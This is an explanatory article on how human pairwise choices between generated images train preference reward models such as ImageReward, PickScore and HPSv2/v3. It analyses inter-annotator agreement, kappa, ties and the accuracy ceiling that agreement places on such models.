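# Human agreement on image preferences, the limits it sets on reward models, and why those models disagree

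## How do choices between two images become a preference score?

A text-to-image generator is a model that makes images from a written description, called the prompt. It returns a different image each time it runs, and two generators can return very different images for the same prompt, so developers need a way to tell which images are better. There is no answer key, so developers rely on people's opinions, usually given as a choice between two images made from the same prompt. The people who record these choices are called annotators.

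Human choices cost money and take time to collect, so several research groups have trained models to predict them. An image preference reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, which is higher for images that people will probably prefer. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning and applies here because developers can also use the number as a signal for training an image generator. Four such models are ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2023, and HPSv3, from 2025. People often use an older measure, CLIP score, for the same purpose, although it was not trained on human preferences. "Scorer" below means any of these five.

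### From a prompt to a label

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, gave their annotators a guide with worked examples. One uses the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". The first image shows elf ears instead of horns. The second is blurry, with badly formed anatomy and repeated elements. The guide ranks the first image higher because, under its rules, an image with clearly better looks and fidelity wins even if the other follows the prompt more closely. Annotators were to decide by the prompt only when two images looked about equally good. Someone without the guide could reasonably have marked the first image down for the elf ears, since the prompt asked for horns.

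The choice is then stored as the prompt, the two images, and the label [1, 0], which means the annotator chose the first image. If they had chosen the second, the label would be [0, 1]. The record does not include the annotator's reason or whether the decision was easy. Wu and colleagues' dataset also does not record which annotator made which choice.

Annotators often rank several images at once, and researchers then break the ranking into pairs. A ranking of k images without ties gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The HPSv2 training data contains 107,515 groups of four images, which at six pairs each makes 645,090 comparisons. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected four to nine images per prompt, so one ranking could yield up to 36 pairs. All the pairs from a ranking come from one person's ordering and cannot contradict one another, so a count of comparisons overstates how much independent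 opinion a dataset holds.

Some datasets also allow a tie. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, store one as [0.5, 0.5].

### The Bradley–Terry model

A label describes a pair, whereas a score belongs to a single image. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams, connects the two. It gives each image one score, r, and makes the chance of preferring one image to another depend only on the difference:

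P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If two images have equal scores, the model predicts that each will get 50 percent of choices. If the first image scores 0.6 higher, exp(−0.6) is about 0.549, and 1/(1 + 0.549) is about 0.65, so the model predicts that 65 percent of choices will go to the first image. If it scores 2 higher, the prediction is 88 percent.

Under this formula, adding 5 to the score of every image made from a prompt changes no probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another score. The gaps between scores also add up. If image A scores 0.6 above B, and B scores 0.6 above C, then A scores 1.2 above C and the model must predict a 77 percent chance that A is preferred to C. The model therefore cannot represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

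To fit the scores, researchers take a neural network that computes r from an image and a prompt, and adjust its parameters to reduce a loss. For one labelled pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

With the gap of 0.6, the loss is 0.44 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring image and 1.04 if the annotator chose the other one. Each training step raises the score of the chosen image and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the choice the annotator did not make, which is 0.35 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. If many annotators judge this pair and 65 percent of them choose the higher-scoring one, the frequent small adjustments in one direction and the rarer large ones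 in the other cancel out at a gap of about 0.6. The fitted gap therefore estimates how people's votes divide, not how much better one image is. A slight improvement that everybody notices would produce a very large gap.

Most training pairs have only one person's label, so the network never receives the 65–35 split. It can approximate such a split only by pooling many similar pairs.

Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write their loss in a different form. They convert the two scores into probabilities with a softmax, exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)), and minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the label and those probabilities. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two forms are equivalent. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(r1) gives the sigmoid above, and with a label of [1, 0] only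 the term for the chosen image remains. When the label is a tie, the loss pulls the two scores together. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 therefore share a training objective, so their differences must come from the network, the data and the details of training.

### How the five scorers are built

CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, using a model that was not trained on people's choices between images. That model, CLIP, was pretrained on 400 million images and captions from the web to match each image to its own caption. One encoder turns an image into a vector, another does the same for text, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures the match. Hessel and colleagues introduced the score in *CLIPScore* (2021) to judge captions written for existing images, and researchers who work on generators have since used it to judge images made from existing prompts.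 *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) restates the full formula, 2.5 × max(cosine, 0), which ranges from 0 to 2.5. Xu and colleagues use the plain cosine, which leaves the order of any two positive scores unchanged.

The reward models start from a pretrained network of this general kind and then train it further on human choices.

| Scorer | Starting network | Human choices | Who chose | Source |
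|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | None | No one | *CLIPScore* |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 | Contracted annotators | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 for training | Web-app users, on their own prompts | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-H | 798,090, of which 645,090 for training | Contracted annotators | Wu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | Contracted annotators and Midjourney users | Ma and colleagues |

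**ImageReward** builds on BLIP, another image-and-text model. It combines BLIP's image and text features through cross-attention, which relates parts of the prompt to parts of the image, and a small network then turns the result into one number. CLIP, by contrast, keeps the image and text separate until it compares their vectors at the end. ImageReward overfitted quickly during training and was most accurate with 70 percent of its transformer layers frozen.

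The 8,878 prompts come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written by real users. A data annotation company supplied the annotators, who had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers and with other annotators before starting. They rated each image on how well it matched the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images. For most tasks, their instructions were to prioritize fidelity and harmlessness over matching the prompt.

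Kirstain and colleagues trained **PickScore** on choices collected through a web app they built. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and kept the winner for the next comparison. The training set covers 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users, whom the researchers reached through social media. Training started from CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, and took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

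The argument for this method is that the person who wrote the prompt, unlike a hired annotator, knows what they hoped to see. Wu and colleagues object that anonymous users make quality control difficult and that a few prompts dominate the data, with 34.9 percent of the examples in Pick-a-Pic having a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues partly correct for repeated prompts in training by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt occurs.

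**HPSv2** also starts from CLIP-H, but its data are quite different. People who write prompts tend to add many style words and artists' names, and about 15 percent of the prompts in DiffusionDB contain the name Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues considered such prompts unfair to generators whose training data lacked those words, and confusing for annotators when the styles conflict, so they had ChatGPT rewrite each one as a plain sentence. One prompt for the goddess Isis listed two artists and asked for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. ChatGPT rewrote it as one sentence about a regal depiction of Isis. The remaining prompts are captions of photographs.

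The training images come from four generators and real photographs, and the test set adds five more generators. The 57 contractors, seven of them quality checkers, had no special training in art. One annotator ranked each training group, while ten ranked each test group.

For **HPSv3**, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images. They added images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. In the part of the data they labelled themselves, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept for training only pairs with a confidence level above 95 percent, which removed close calls. They also added 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward's data to their own dataset, bringing the final model's training set to about 1.5 million pairs.

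HPSv3 also replaces the single score with a mean and a spread for each image, and training treats the image's score as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. The predicted probability that one image is preferred is the sigmoid of the score difference, averaged over the draws for both images. A wide spread pulls this probability towards 50 percent even when the means are far apart, which allows for uncertain labels in a way that a single score cannot. The spread does not distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual taste.

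### Checking a scorer, and using it

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which a scorer gives the higher number to the image that humans labeled as better. Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy when there are no ties. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so a scorer that puts the preferred image ahead by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 3.

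Published accuracies do not all follow this definition exactly. Xu and colleagues average the accuracy over prompts. Kirstain and colleagues let the scorer predict a tie, and award half a point when only one of the prediction and the label is a tie. A scorer that always predicted a tie would get half a point for each decided pair and a full point for each real tie, so it would score above 50 percent. Any accuracy on their test set has to be compared with the random baseline, which is 56.8 percent.

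Inter-annotator agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same image. Preference accuracy compares a scorer with a label, which may be one person's choice or the majority label, meaning the image that most members of a panel chose. In ImageReward's data, inter-annotator agreement and the model's preference accuracy are both about 65 percent, but the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

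Scorers have two common uses, which require different things of the scores. One is choosing between images made from the same prompt. For each of 100 prompts, Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Only the order of the scores matters for this use, and preference accuracy measures a closely related ability.

The other use is to rank generators. Researchers run each generator on the same list of prompts, score every image and average the scores. For CLIP score, this is a plain average over image–text pairs, as *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes for captioning systems. The HPSv2 benchmark uses 3,200 prompts, 800 in each of four styles, and Wu and colleagues report a separate average for each style. Every generator must get the same prompts because the Bradley–Terry loss compares images only within a prompt, so it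 does not determine the overall level of each prompt's scores.

An average also depends on the size of each gap between scores. Suppose generator A's image scores 0.2 higher than generator B's on three prompts and 1.0 lower on a fourth. A wins three of the four comparisons, but B's average is 0.1 higher. Even if all four choices match the human labels, ranking by average puts B first, though people chose it less often. To compare 45 generator configurations, Kirstain and colleagues instead converted PickScore's predictions into wins and losses and computed Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the example above, Elo would rank A first.

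## How often do two people choose the same image?

Suppose that 70 percent of all possible annotators would prefer the first image of a certain pair. Call this percentage the pair's vote share, p. Two annotators drawn at random both choose the first image with probability p × p, which is 49 percent here, and both choose the second with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), which is 9 percent. Together that makes 58 percent:

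agreement on one pair = p² + (1 − p)²

If 70 percent of people prefer one of two images, two people picked at random agree 58 percent of the time and disagree 42 percent of the time. Agreement rises to 68 percent for an 80–20 split and 82 percent for a 90–10 split, and falls to 50 percent for an even split.

A dataset's inter-annotator agreement is the chance that two people choose the same image, averaged over its image pairs. Very different datasets can have the same average. Agreement would be 65 percent if every pair split the vote about 77–23, or if everyone agreed on 30 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest.

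### Agreement in ImageReward and HPD v2

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 40 prompts with 778 pairs of images. Wu and colleagues measured it on the test set of HPD v2, the dataset behind HPSv2.

| Who is compared | Dataset | Image pairs | Agreement (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | ImageReward | 778 | 65.3 ± 5.6 |
| Two researchers | ImageReward | 778 | 71.2 ± 11.1 |
| A researcher and an annotator | ImageReward | 778 | 65.3 ± 8.5 |
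| Two annotators | HPD v2 | 15,300 | 78.1 |
| An annotator and the averaged ranking | HPD v2 | 15,300 | 85.0 |

The researchers in the ImageReward study wrote the annotation rules, so one would expect them to apply the rules more uniformly than the people they hired. The figures suggest they did, but the margins of error are too wide to confirm it. If the 778 pairs were independent, the standard error on a rate of 65 percent would be about 1.7 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from only 40 prompts, with about 19 pairs each.

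The HPD v2 test set has 400 groups of images, each made from one prompt. Every group contains one image from each of nine generators, and 100 of the groups also contain a real photograph. Nine images give 36 pairs and ten give 45, for a total of 15,300 pairs. Ten annotators judged each pair, making 153,000 choices. Each image pair therefore allows 45 comparisons between annotators, which provide far more evidence about agreement than two annotators would.

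An annotator agrees more often with the averaged ranking than with another annotator because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. If the annotator's own ranking is one of the ten averaged, that raises the 85.0 percent slightly.

Agreement between annotators is about 13 points higher in HPD v2 than in ImageReward. Much of that difference, perhaps all of it, comes from the images they compared.

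### Agreement depends on which images people compare

Wu and colleagues break their agreement figure down by the two sources that supplied the images. There are 45 combinations, and these are some of them:

| Sources compared | Agreement (percent) |
|---|---|
| GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 93.1 |
| GLIDE and DALL·E 2 | 91.5 |
| VQGAN+CLIP and real photographs | 88.2 |
| FuseDream and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.1 |
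| LAFITE and VQ-Diffusion | 72.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1 |
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6 |

All nine generators date from 2022 or earlier. The small public version of GLIDE that Wu and colleagues used was the weakest, and almost everyone prefers a Stable Diffusion 2.0 image to one of its images. When two generators are about equally good, agreement falls to between 60 and 70 percent, whether both are strong or both are weak. People choosing between a real photograph and a Stable Diffusion 2.0 image agreed no more often than people choosing between images from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

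The plain average of all 45 combinations is 77.9 percent, close to the reported 78.1. But only eight of the 45 lie between 70 and 80 percent, while 14 are below 70 and 23 are above 80, so the reported figure describes few of them.

Four of the generators in HPD v2 are stronger than the rest: the two versions of Stable Diffusion, CogView2 and DALL·E 2. Agreement averages 65.1 percent across the six pairings of these four, and 84.9 percent when one of them is paired with one of the other five. ImageReward's images all come from Stable Diffusion, and its annotators agreed 65.3 percent of the time. The two groups of annotators therefore agreed at nearly the same rate on images of comparable quality, and HPD v2 reaches 78 percent overall because its test set includes many pairs of unequal quality. The 68.0 percent that Kirstain and colleagues report for human experts on Pick-a-Pic, another collection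 made up mostly of Stable Diffusion images, is similarly low.

Wu and colleagues also find that agreement rises with the gap between two generators' HPSv2 scores. This is weaker evidence than the breakdown by generator, because HPSv2 was trained on choices made by the same team of annotators, so its score gap is already a prediction of how they will vote.

Even the lowest figure is well above the 50 percent agreement expected by chance. If people split the same way on every pair of images, 61.6 percent agreement would mean that about 74 percent preferred one image and 26 percent the other. Two generators can be equally good on average while one fails badly on a given prompt, and people tend to notice.

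A newer study found high pairwise agreement, 83.8 percent, among annotators comparing images from two versions of one generator. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts about coloured shapes, using a program that checks whether an image has the requested counts, colours and positions. Annotators compared the trained version with the original on 160 ordinary prompts and preferred the trained version 71.6 percent of the time.

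These two percentages measure different things. If 71.6 percent of people had preferred the trained version's image on every prompt, two annotators would have agreed only about 59 percent of the time. They agreed far more often than that, so most prompts must have had a clear winner. The trained version won on most prompts and clearly lost on some others. The choice of prompts probably raised agreement, because many came from benchmarks that test for particular objects, quantities or written words, and two people who count the objects in an image will usually get the same number. The study is small and covers one generator, so it doesn't show that people now agree more about images in general.

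### Kappa, and what ties do to it

Two people who choose at random will agree half the time, so some researchers subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The result is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each answer. Fleiss's kappa covers more than two annotators, averaging the observed agreement over all pairs and calculating chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers.

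When annotators must choose one of two images shown in random order, chance agreement is 50 percent. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, which sets chance agreement to zero but adds no new information. The 65.3 percent agreement in ImageReward becomes a kappa of 0.31, and the 78.1 percent in HPD v2 becomes 0.56. Within HPD v2, the range from 61.6 to 93.1 percent becomes 0.23 to 0.86.

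Chance agreement depends on whether the answers are coded as the names of the generators or as "first" and "second". If every annotator behind the 83.8 percent agreement from Li and colleagues chose the trained version 71.6 percent of the time, chance agreement by generator name would be 0.716² + 0.284², or 59 percent, and kappa would be 0.60. The same choices coded as first and second image would give a kappa of 0.68. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the answers were coded.

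Ties have a larger effect. Imagine two annotators who judge 200 pairs and may call any of them a tie:

| | B chose the first | B chose the second | B called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose the first | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| A chose the second | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| A called a tie | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Both annotators picked an image on 120 pairs, and they picked the same one on 100 of these. Without the pairs with a tie, agreement is 83 percent and kappa is 0.67.

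If a tie counts as a third answer, the annotators agree on 50 + 50 + 20 pairs out of 200, which is 60 percent. Each chose the first image 37.5 percent of the time, the second 37.5 percent and a tie 25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.375² + 0.375² + 0.25², or 34 percent. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.39.

Finally, suppose the annotators could not call a tie and tossed a coin instead. They would agree on about half of the 80 pairs on which at least one of them wanted a tie. That makes 140 agreements out of 200, or 70 percent. The opinions are the same in all three cases, but the agreement rate is 83, 60 or 70 percent.

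HPD v2 has no ties. Its 153,000 choices are exactly the number that ten complete rankings of every group would produce. ImageReward allowed ties, and its annotation screen sometimes required them. Annotators dragged the images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. Nine images fit only if four slots hold two each, so a ranking of nine always has four ties and gives 32 decided pairs instead of 36. The dataset as a whole shows a similar loss. The 10,000 prompts Xu and colleagues selected offered 177,304 pairs to label, about 17.7 per prompt. The 8,878 prompts with valid annotations produced 136,892 comparisons, about 15.4 per prompt. Ties could explain most of that 13 percent drop per prompt. Since the pairs that people tie tend to be closely matched, leaving them out raises the agreement on the rest.

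### An annotator against the majority

Xu and colleagues also compared individual annotators with the "annotator ensemble", which they define as the image that most people considered better. Individual annotators agreed with this majority choice 53.9 percent of the time (± 5.8) and with each other 65.3 percent of the time. Annotators therefore seem to match a single colleague more often than they match the majority.

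Under the stated definition this should not happen. On a pair that splits 70–30, a random annotator agrees with the majority 70 percent of the time and with another random annotator 58 percent of the time. For any split, if m is the larger vote share, agreement with the majority is m and agreement between two individuals is m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m). The latter is a weighted average of m and the smaller share, 1 − m, so it cannot exceed m. If the people and the pairs are the same and there are no ties, the figure for the majority must be at least 65.3 percent, apart from sampling error.

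Other comparisons in the same table show higher agreement with the ensemble than with individual annotators, as expected if the majority label removes some of the noise in individual choices. Researchers agreed with individual annotators 65.3 percent of the time and with the ensemble 73.4 percent. The ImageReward model matched individual annotators on 65.3 percent of pairs and the ensemble on 70.5 percent.

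Split votes could produce a low number. If the ensemble consisted of two other annotators, and every disagreement between those two counted as a miss, a rate of 65.3 percent between individuals would imply 48 percent agreement with the ensemble. But the same rule would also have lowered the researchers' agreement with the ensemble, which stayed high. The appendix section on hiring also mentions the ensemble as one of the standards that applicants had to match, but gives no formula. A misprint, or a calculation that doesn't match the caption, seems more likely than real disagreement between annotators and their own majority.

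Wu and colleagues nevertheless copied the number into their own comparison. Their table lists 65.3 and 53.9 percent for ImageReward and 78.1 and 85.0 percent for HPD v2. They don't comment on the second figure being lower than the first for ImageReward but higher for HPD v2. For agreement between an individual and the group, 85.0 percent is more credible than 53.9 percent, although it applies to a test set with many easy pairs.

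### Instructions and hiring

One image can look better while the other follows the prompt more closely, and without instructions, people will weigh these two qualities differently. Instructions on which quality takes priority make annotators agree more often, even if their own preferences stay the same.

ImageReward and HPD v2 share the rule that image quality comes first. Xu and colleagues make an exception in ImageReward. An image that clearly matches the text better should rank higher if it is only slightly worse in fidelity and harmlessness and its content is not sensitive. Annotators have to judge for themselves what counts as "clearly" and "slightly". For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues ask for "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and encourage personal preference. In their example of a close call, the prompt describes a ginger-haired mouse who works as a mechanic, and the image that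 shows the mechanic should win.

Ma and colleagues gave shorter instructions for HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3. They told annotators to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and the match with the prompt together, and to ignore image size. The instructions warn against judging only by the match with the prompt, but do not rank the other criteria.

Two annotators with the same taste could also disagree about the images because they understood the prompt differently. The guide for HPD v2 warns that machine translation may garble names in the prompts and recommends searching online for anything unfamiliar.

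We can't easily tell from the published rates how much the instructions affect agreement, because each dataset used its own images and only one set of instructions. The rates measure how often people agree when they follow those instructions. People might agree more or less often about images they made for themselves.

All three groups also selected their annotators partly by agreement. Besides the entry test, Xu and colleagues had inspectors check every annotation and reassign invalid ones. The 65.3 percent agreement reflects this selection, and unselected people might well agree less.

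Wu and colleagues screened applicants more leniently. Applicants ranked the images in 300 groups, and quality checkers looked at whether each applicant's favourite was among the checkers' own top two. An applicant with a low score could still get the job by giving good reasons for their choices. The researchers hired 61 percent of applicants.

To set the entry test for HPDv3, twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, with what Ma and colleagues call an 80 percent convergence rate. Each applicant then judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the reference answer on at least 16. An applicant who guessed would pass less than 1 percent of the time. A careful applicant who agreed with the artists on 65 percent of pairs would pass about 12 percent of the time, and one who agreed on 80 percent would pass about 63 percent. The test therefore excludes most careful people whose taste differs from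 the artists', as well as careless people.

### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

Panels of 9 to 19 annotators labelled HPDv3. Ma and colleagues' paper gives a threshold of 95 percent confidence for the pairs that trained HPSv3 and a threshold of 90 percent agreement for the dataset.

The supplement applies the two numbers at separate steps, with an agreement threshold of 0.9 for annotation and a confidence score of at least 0.95 for training. Agreement and confidence are different quantities. One example in the supplement has a confidence score of 0.98, although only eight of nine annotators (88.9 percent) gave the same answer. Another has a lower confidence score, 0.95, even though more people labeled it and a larger share of them agreed (18 of 19, or 94.7 percent).

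No obvious formula fits both examples. If confidence measured the strength of the evidence that votes were not random, eight votes out of nine would give 0.98, as reported, but 18 out of 19 would give more than 0.99. The supplement also lists response times and a "capability" score for some annotators, so the calculation may use these. The second example also gives the count as 19 out of 19, which would be 100 percent, not 94.7. Both examples describe annotators as identifying synthetic images, which is a different task from choosing the image they prefer.

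If the 90 percent threshold refers to the share of votes, a panel of nine annotators must be unanimous. With 10 to 19 annotators, at most one may dissent, since even 17 votes out of 19 is only 89.5 percent. A 95 percent threshold on the share of votes would require unanimity on every panel, because even 18 out of 19 falls short. The example with eight votes out of nine would then fail, so the 95 percent must refer to the separate confidence score.

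If 95 percent of the population prefers the same image in a pair, a panel of nine will be unanimous about 63 percent of the time. The chance falls to about 13 percent for an 80–20 split and 0.4 percent for an even split. The filter therefore discards most pairs on which a substantial minority prefers the other image. Agreement is high among the remaining pairs because the researchers selected for it. Calculating the agreement rate for all the pairs that annotators saw would also require the votes on the rejected pairs.

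Some pairs in HPDv3 and in HPSv3's training data were not judged by such a panel. Each Midjourney pair records the choice of the one user who made the images. The older training pairs from HPD v2 had a single annotator each, so they could not be filtered by panel agreement. Ma and colleagues instead trained a model on hand-picked good examples and used it to decide which of those pairs to include.

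### Why HPD v2 has two different figures

Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9 percent for HPD v2 and 76.5 percent for HPDv3. Wu and colleagues had reported 78.1 percent agreement for HPD v2. Both HPD v2 figures must come from the test set, since each training group had only one annotator.

The supplement describes convergence as agreement among annotators on image pairs that share a prompt, but gives no formula. The average of 76.5 percent is too low to be ordinary agreement between two annotators on the image pairs that passed a 90 percent vote. The most divided panel that could pass splits nine to one, and even then 36 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree, which is 80 percent. Either Ma and colleagues computed convergence before they removed any image pairs, or they measured something else.

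Convergence might be a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. With two possible answers, 59.9 percent on that scale would mean 80.0 percent agreement, close to Wu and colleagues' 78.1. The 76.5 percent for HPDv3 would mean 88.3 percent, which the filter would allow. Convergence might also be the share of pairs on which the panel reached some fixed level of consensus. The description doesn't directly support either reading, so the 59.9 percent doesn't show that Wu and colleagues overstated their agreement. The artists' 80 percent convergence rate is ambiguous in the same way and can't safely be compared with the agreement rates of ordinary annotators.

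Ma and colleagues take the higher agreement among HPDv3's annotators as a sign that their dataset is better. Their annotation may be more careful, but the images alone could produce such a difference. HPDv3 includes images from GLIDE and the first versions of Stable Diffusion, images from FLUX.1, a much stronger generator from 2024, and photographs selected for their quality. Almost any panel would vote nearly unanimously on a pair with one image from GLIDE and one from FLUX.1. Both teams would have to annotate the same pairs to show which one is more consistent.

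## Does human agreement limit how accurate a model can be?

Annotators in ImageReward's data agree with each other on about 65 percent of image pairs, but a model can predict an annotator's choice more often than that. It can do so by always choosing the image that most people prefer, whereas each annotator reports their own preference, which is sometimes a minority one.

Take the earlier example of a pair with a vote share of 70 percent, on which two random annotators agree 58 percent of the time. A model that names the first image is right whenever the annotator belongs to the 70 percent, so its accuracy on this pair is 70 percent. No predictor can do better unless it knows something about the particular annotator. For any vote share:

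best accuracy on one pair = max(p, 1 − p)

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, use one formula to calculate both the human agreement rate and the highest accuracy a model can reach. If a fraction p of annotators prefer the first image in a pair, and a predictor picks that image with probability q, the predictor matches a random annotator with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Another annotator from the same population has q = p, so two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The formula is linear in q, so a predictor is most accurate when it always picks the image most annotators prefer.

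| Larger vote share (percent) | Two annotators agree (percent) | Best predictor is right (percent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 52 | 60 | 8 |
| 70 | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 68 | 80 | 12 |
| 90 | 82 | 90 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If m is the larger vote share, the difference is (1 − m)(2m − 1). It is never negative, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when the vote splits 75–25.

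The accuracy ceiling of a set of pairs is the highest preference accuracy that any predictor could reach on it. When each label is one random annotator's choice, the ceiling is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first image. A model reaches this ceiling by always choosing the image that most annotators prefer, so its accuracy can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree. HPSv2 is right on 83.3 percent of the HPD v2 test set, although two annotators agree on only 78.1 percent. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained on many people's choices can learn their average preference and so exceed a single person's accuracy.

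### What an agreement rate says about the ceiling

Researchers usually publish an average agreement rate rather than the vote share for each pair. The average still gives a range for the ceiling on a model's accuracy.

The lowest possible ceiling is the agreement rate, because the best predictor does at least as well as a second annotator on every pair. The ceiling is that low only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. With 65.3 percent agreement, 30.6 percent of the pairs would be unanimous and 69.4 percent evenly split. A perfect model would get all of the unanimous pairs and half of the evenly split pairs right, for an accuracy of 65.3 percent.

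For the top of the range, write a for the agreement on one pair. Since a = m² + (1 − m)², it follows that 2a − 1 = (2m − 1)², and therefore:

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The square root is a concave function, so the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. If A is the average agreement, this gives the upper bound in one line:

ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals this bound when voters split in the same proportion on every image pair. The quantity under the square root, 2A − 1, is the kappa when people choose between two images shown in random order.

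| Average agreement (percent) | Lowest possible ceiling (percent) | Highest possible ceiling (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | 60.0 | 72.4 |
| 65.3, as in ImageReward | 65.3 | 77.7 |
| 78.1, as in HPD v2 | 78.1 | 87.5 |
| 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.7 |

A model with 70 percent accuracy on pairs with 65.3 percent agreement might therefore be almost 8 points below the ceiling or already at it. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

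More detailed voting data narrows the range, but sometimes only slightly. Wu and colleagues publish agreement for each of the 45 combinations of image sources in HPD v2. Applying the formula to each combination and averaging the results, weighted by number of pairs, lowers the top of the range from 87.5 to about 86.7 percent. The true ceiling may be lower still, because people also split more evenly on some pairs than on others within a combination.

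Averaging the larger share of the votes on each pair gives too high a ceiling when panels are small. If a population is evenly split on a pair, the larger share will average 62 percent by chance with ten votes and 69 percent with five. The excess over 50 percent is random noise, which even a perfect model could not predict.

The 85.0 percent agreement between one annotator and the averaged ranking in HPD v2 is a rough estimate of the same kind. As expected, it falls within the range of 78.1 to 87.5 percent.

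The range for ImageReward is wider than the table shows, because the agreement rate is uncertain. If the published margin of 5.6 points is right, agreement could be from 59.7 to 70.9 percent, and the ceiling from 59.7 to 82.3 percent. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on different prompts from those they used to measure agreement. They chose the 466 test prompts from the work of annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. Those annotators may well agree more with one another too, which would make the ceiling on the test set higher than the one based on 65.3 percent agreement.

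### Majority labels raise the ceiling

So far each label has been one person's choice. The majority label from a panel is easier to predict, because a panel is more likely than a single person to choose the image that most people prefer.

Suppose 65 percent of people prefer the first of two images. A single annotator chooses it 65 percent of the time. A panel of three chooses it by majority vote if all three members do, with probability 0.65³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35, for a total of 71.8 percent. For a panel of nine, the figure is 82.8 percent. A model that always chooses the first image has these same accuracies, so the highest possible accuracy on this pair rises from 65 percent with one annotator to 82.8 percent with nine, even though people's opinions haven't changed.

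| Population's vote share (percent) | One annotator (percent) | Majority of three (percent) | Majority of nine (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 55 | 57.5 | 62.1 |
| 65 | 65 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
| 75 | 75 | 84.4 | 95.1 |
| 90 | 90 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Panels with an even number of members can tie. When the population splits 65–35, a panel of ten annotators ties about 15 percent of the time. If a coin flip breaks those ties, the panel's choice matches the population's 82.8 percent of the time, the same as with nine annotators.

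Larger panels raise the accuracy ceiling a great deal on moderately contested pairs but not at all on evenly split ones, where the majority of any panel is still random. The ceiling can therefore fall within a much wider range, and the agreement rate between individuals is a very poor guide to how accurate a model could be on majority labels. For example, with 65.3 percent agreement between individuals and labels from panels of nine, the ceiling is still 65.3 percent if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, but 96.9 percent if every pair splits the vote about 78–22.

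People also match majority labels more often than they match one person's labels, but they gain less than a model does. On the 65–35 pair, two individuals agree 54.5 percent of the time, and an individual outside the panel agrees with the majority of nine 59.8 percent of the time. The best predictor's accuracy rises from 65 to 82.8 percent, so its lead over a human grows from 10.5 to 23 points, although it has no more information about the images. A model's accuracy on majority labels should therefore be compared with people's accuracy on the same labels.

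Removing close calls from a test set also raises the accuracy ceiling. If, in every remaining pair, at least 90 percent of the population prefers one image, the ceiling is at least 90 percent even when each label is a single person's vote.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that annotators vote independently and come from the same population as the person whose choice the model predicts. It also assumes that nobody calls a tie and that the model has no information about who the annotator is.

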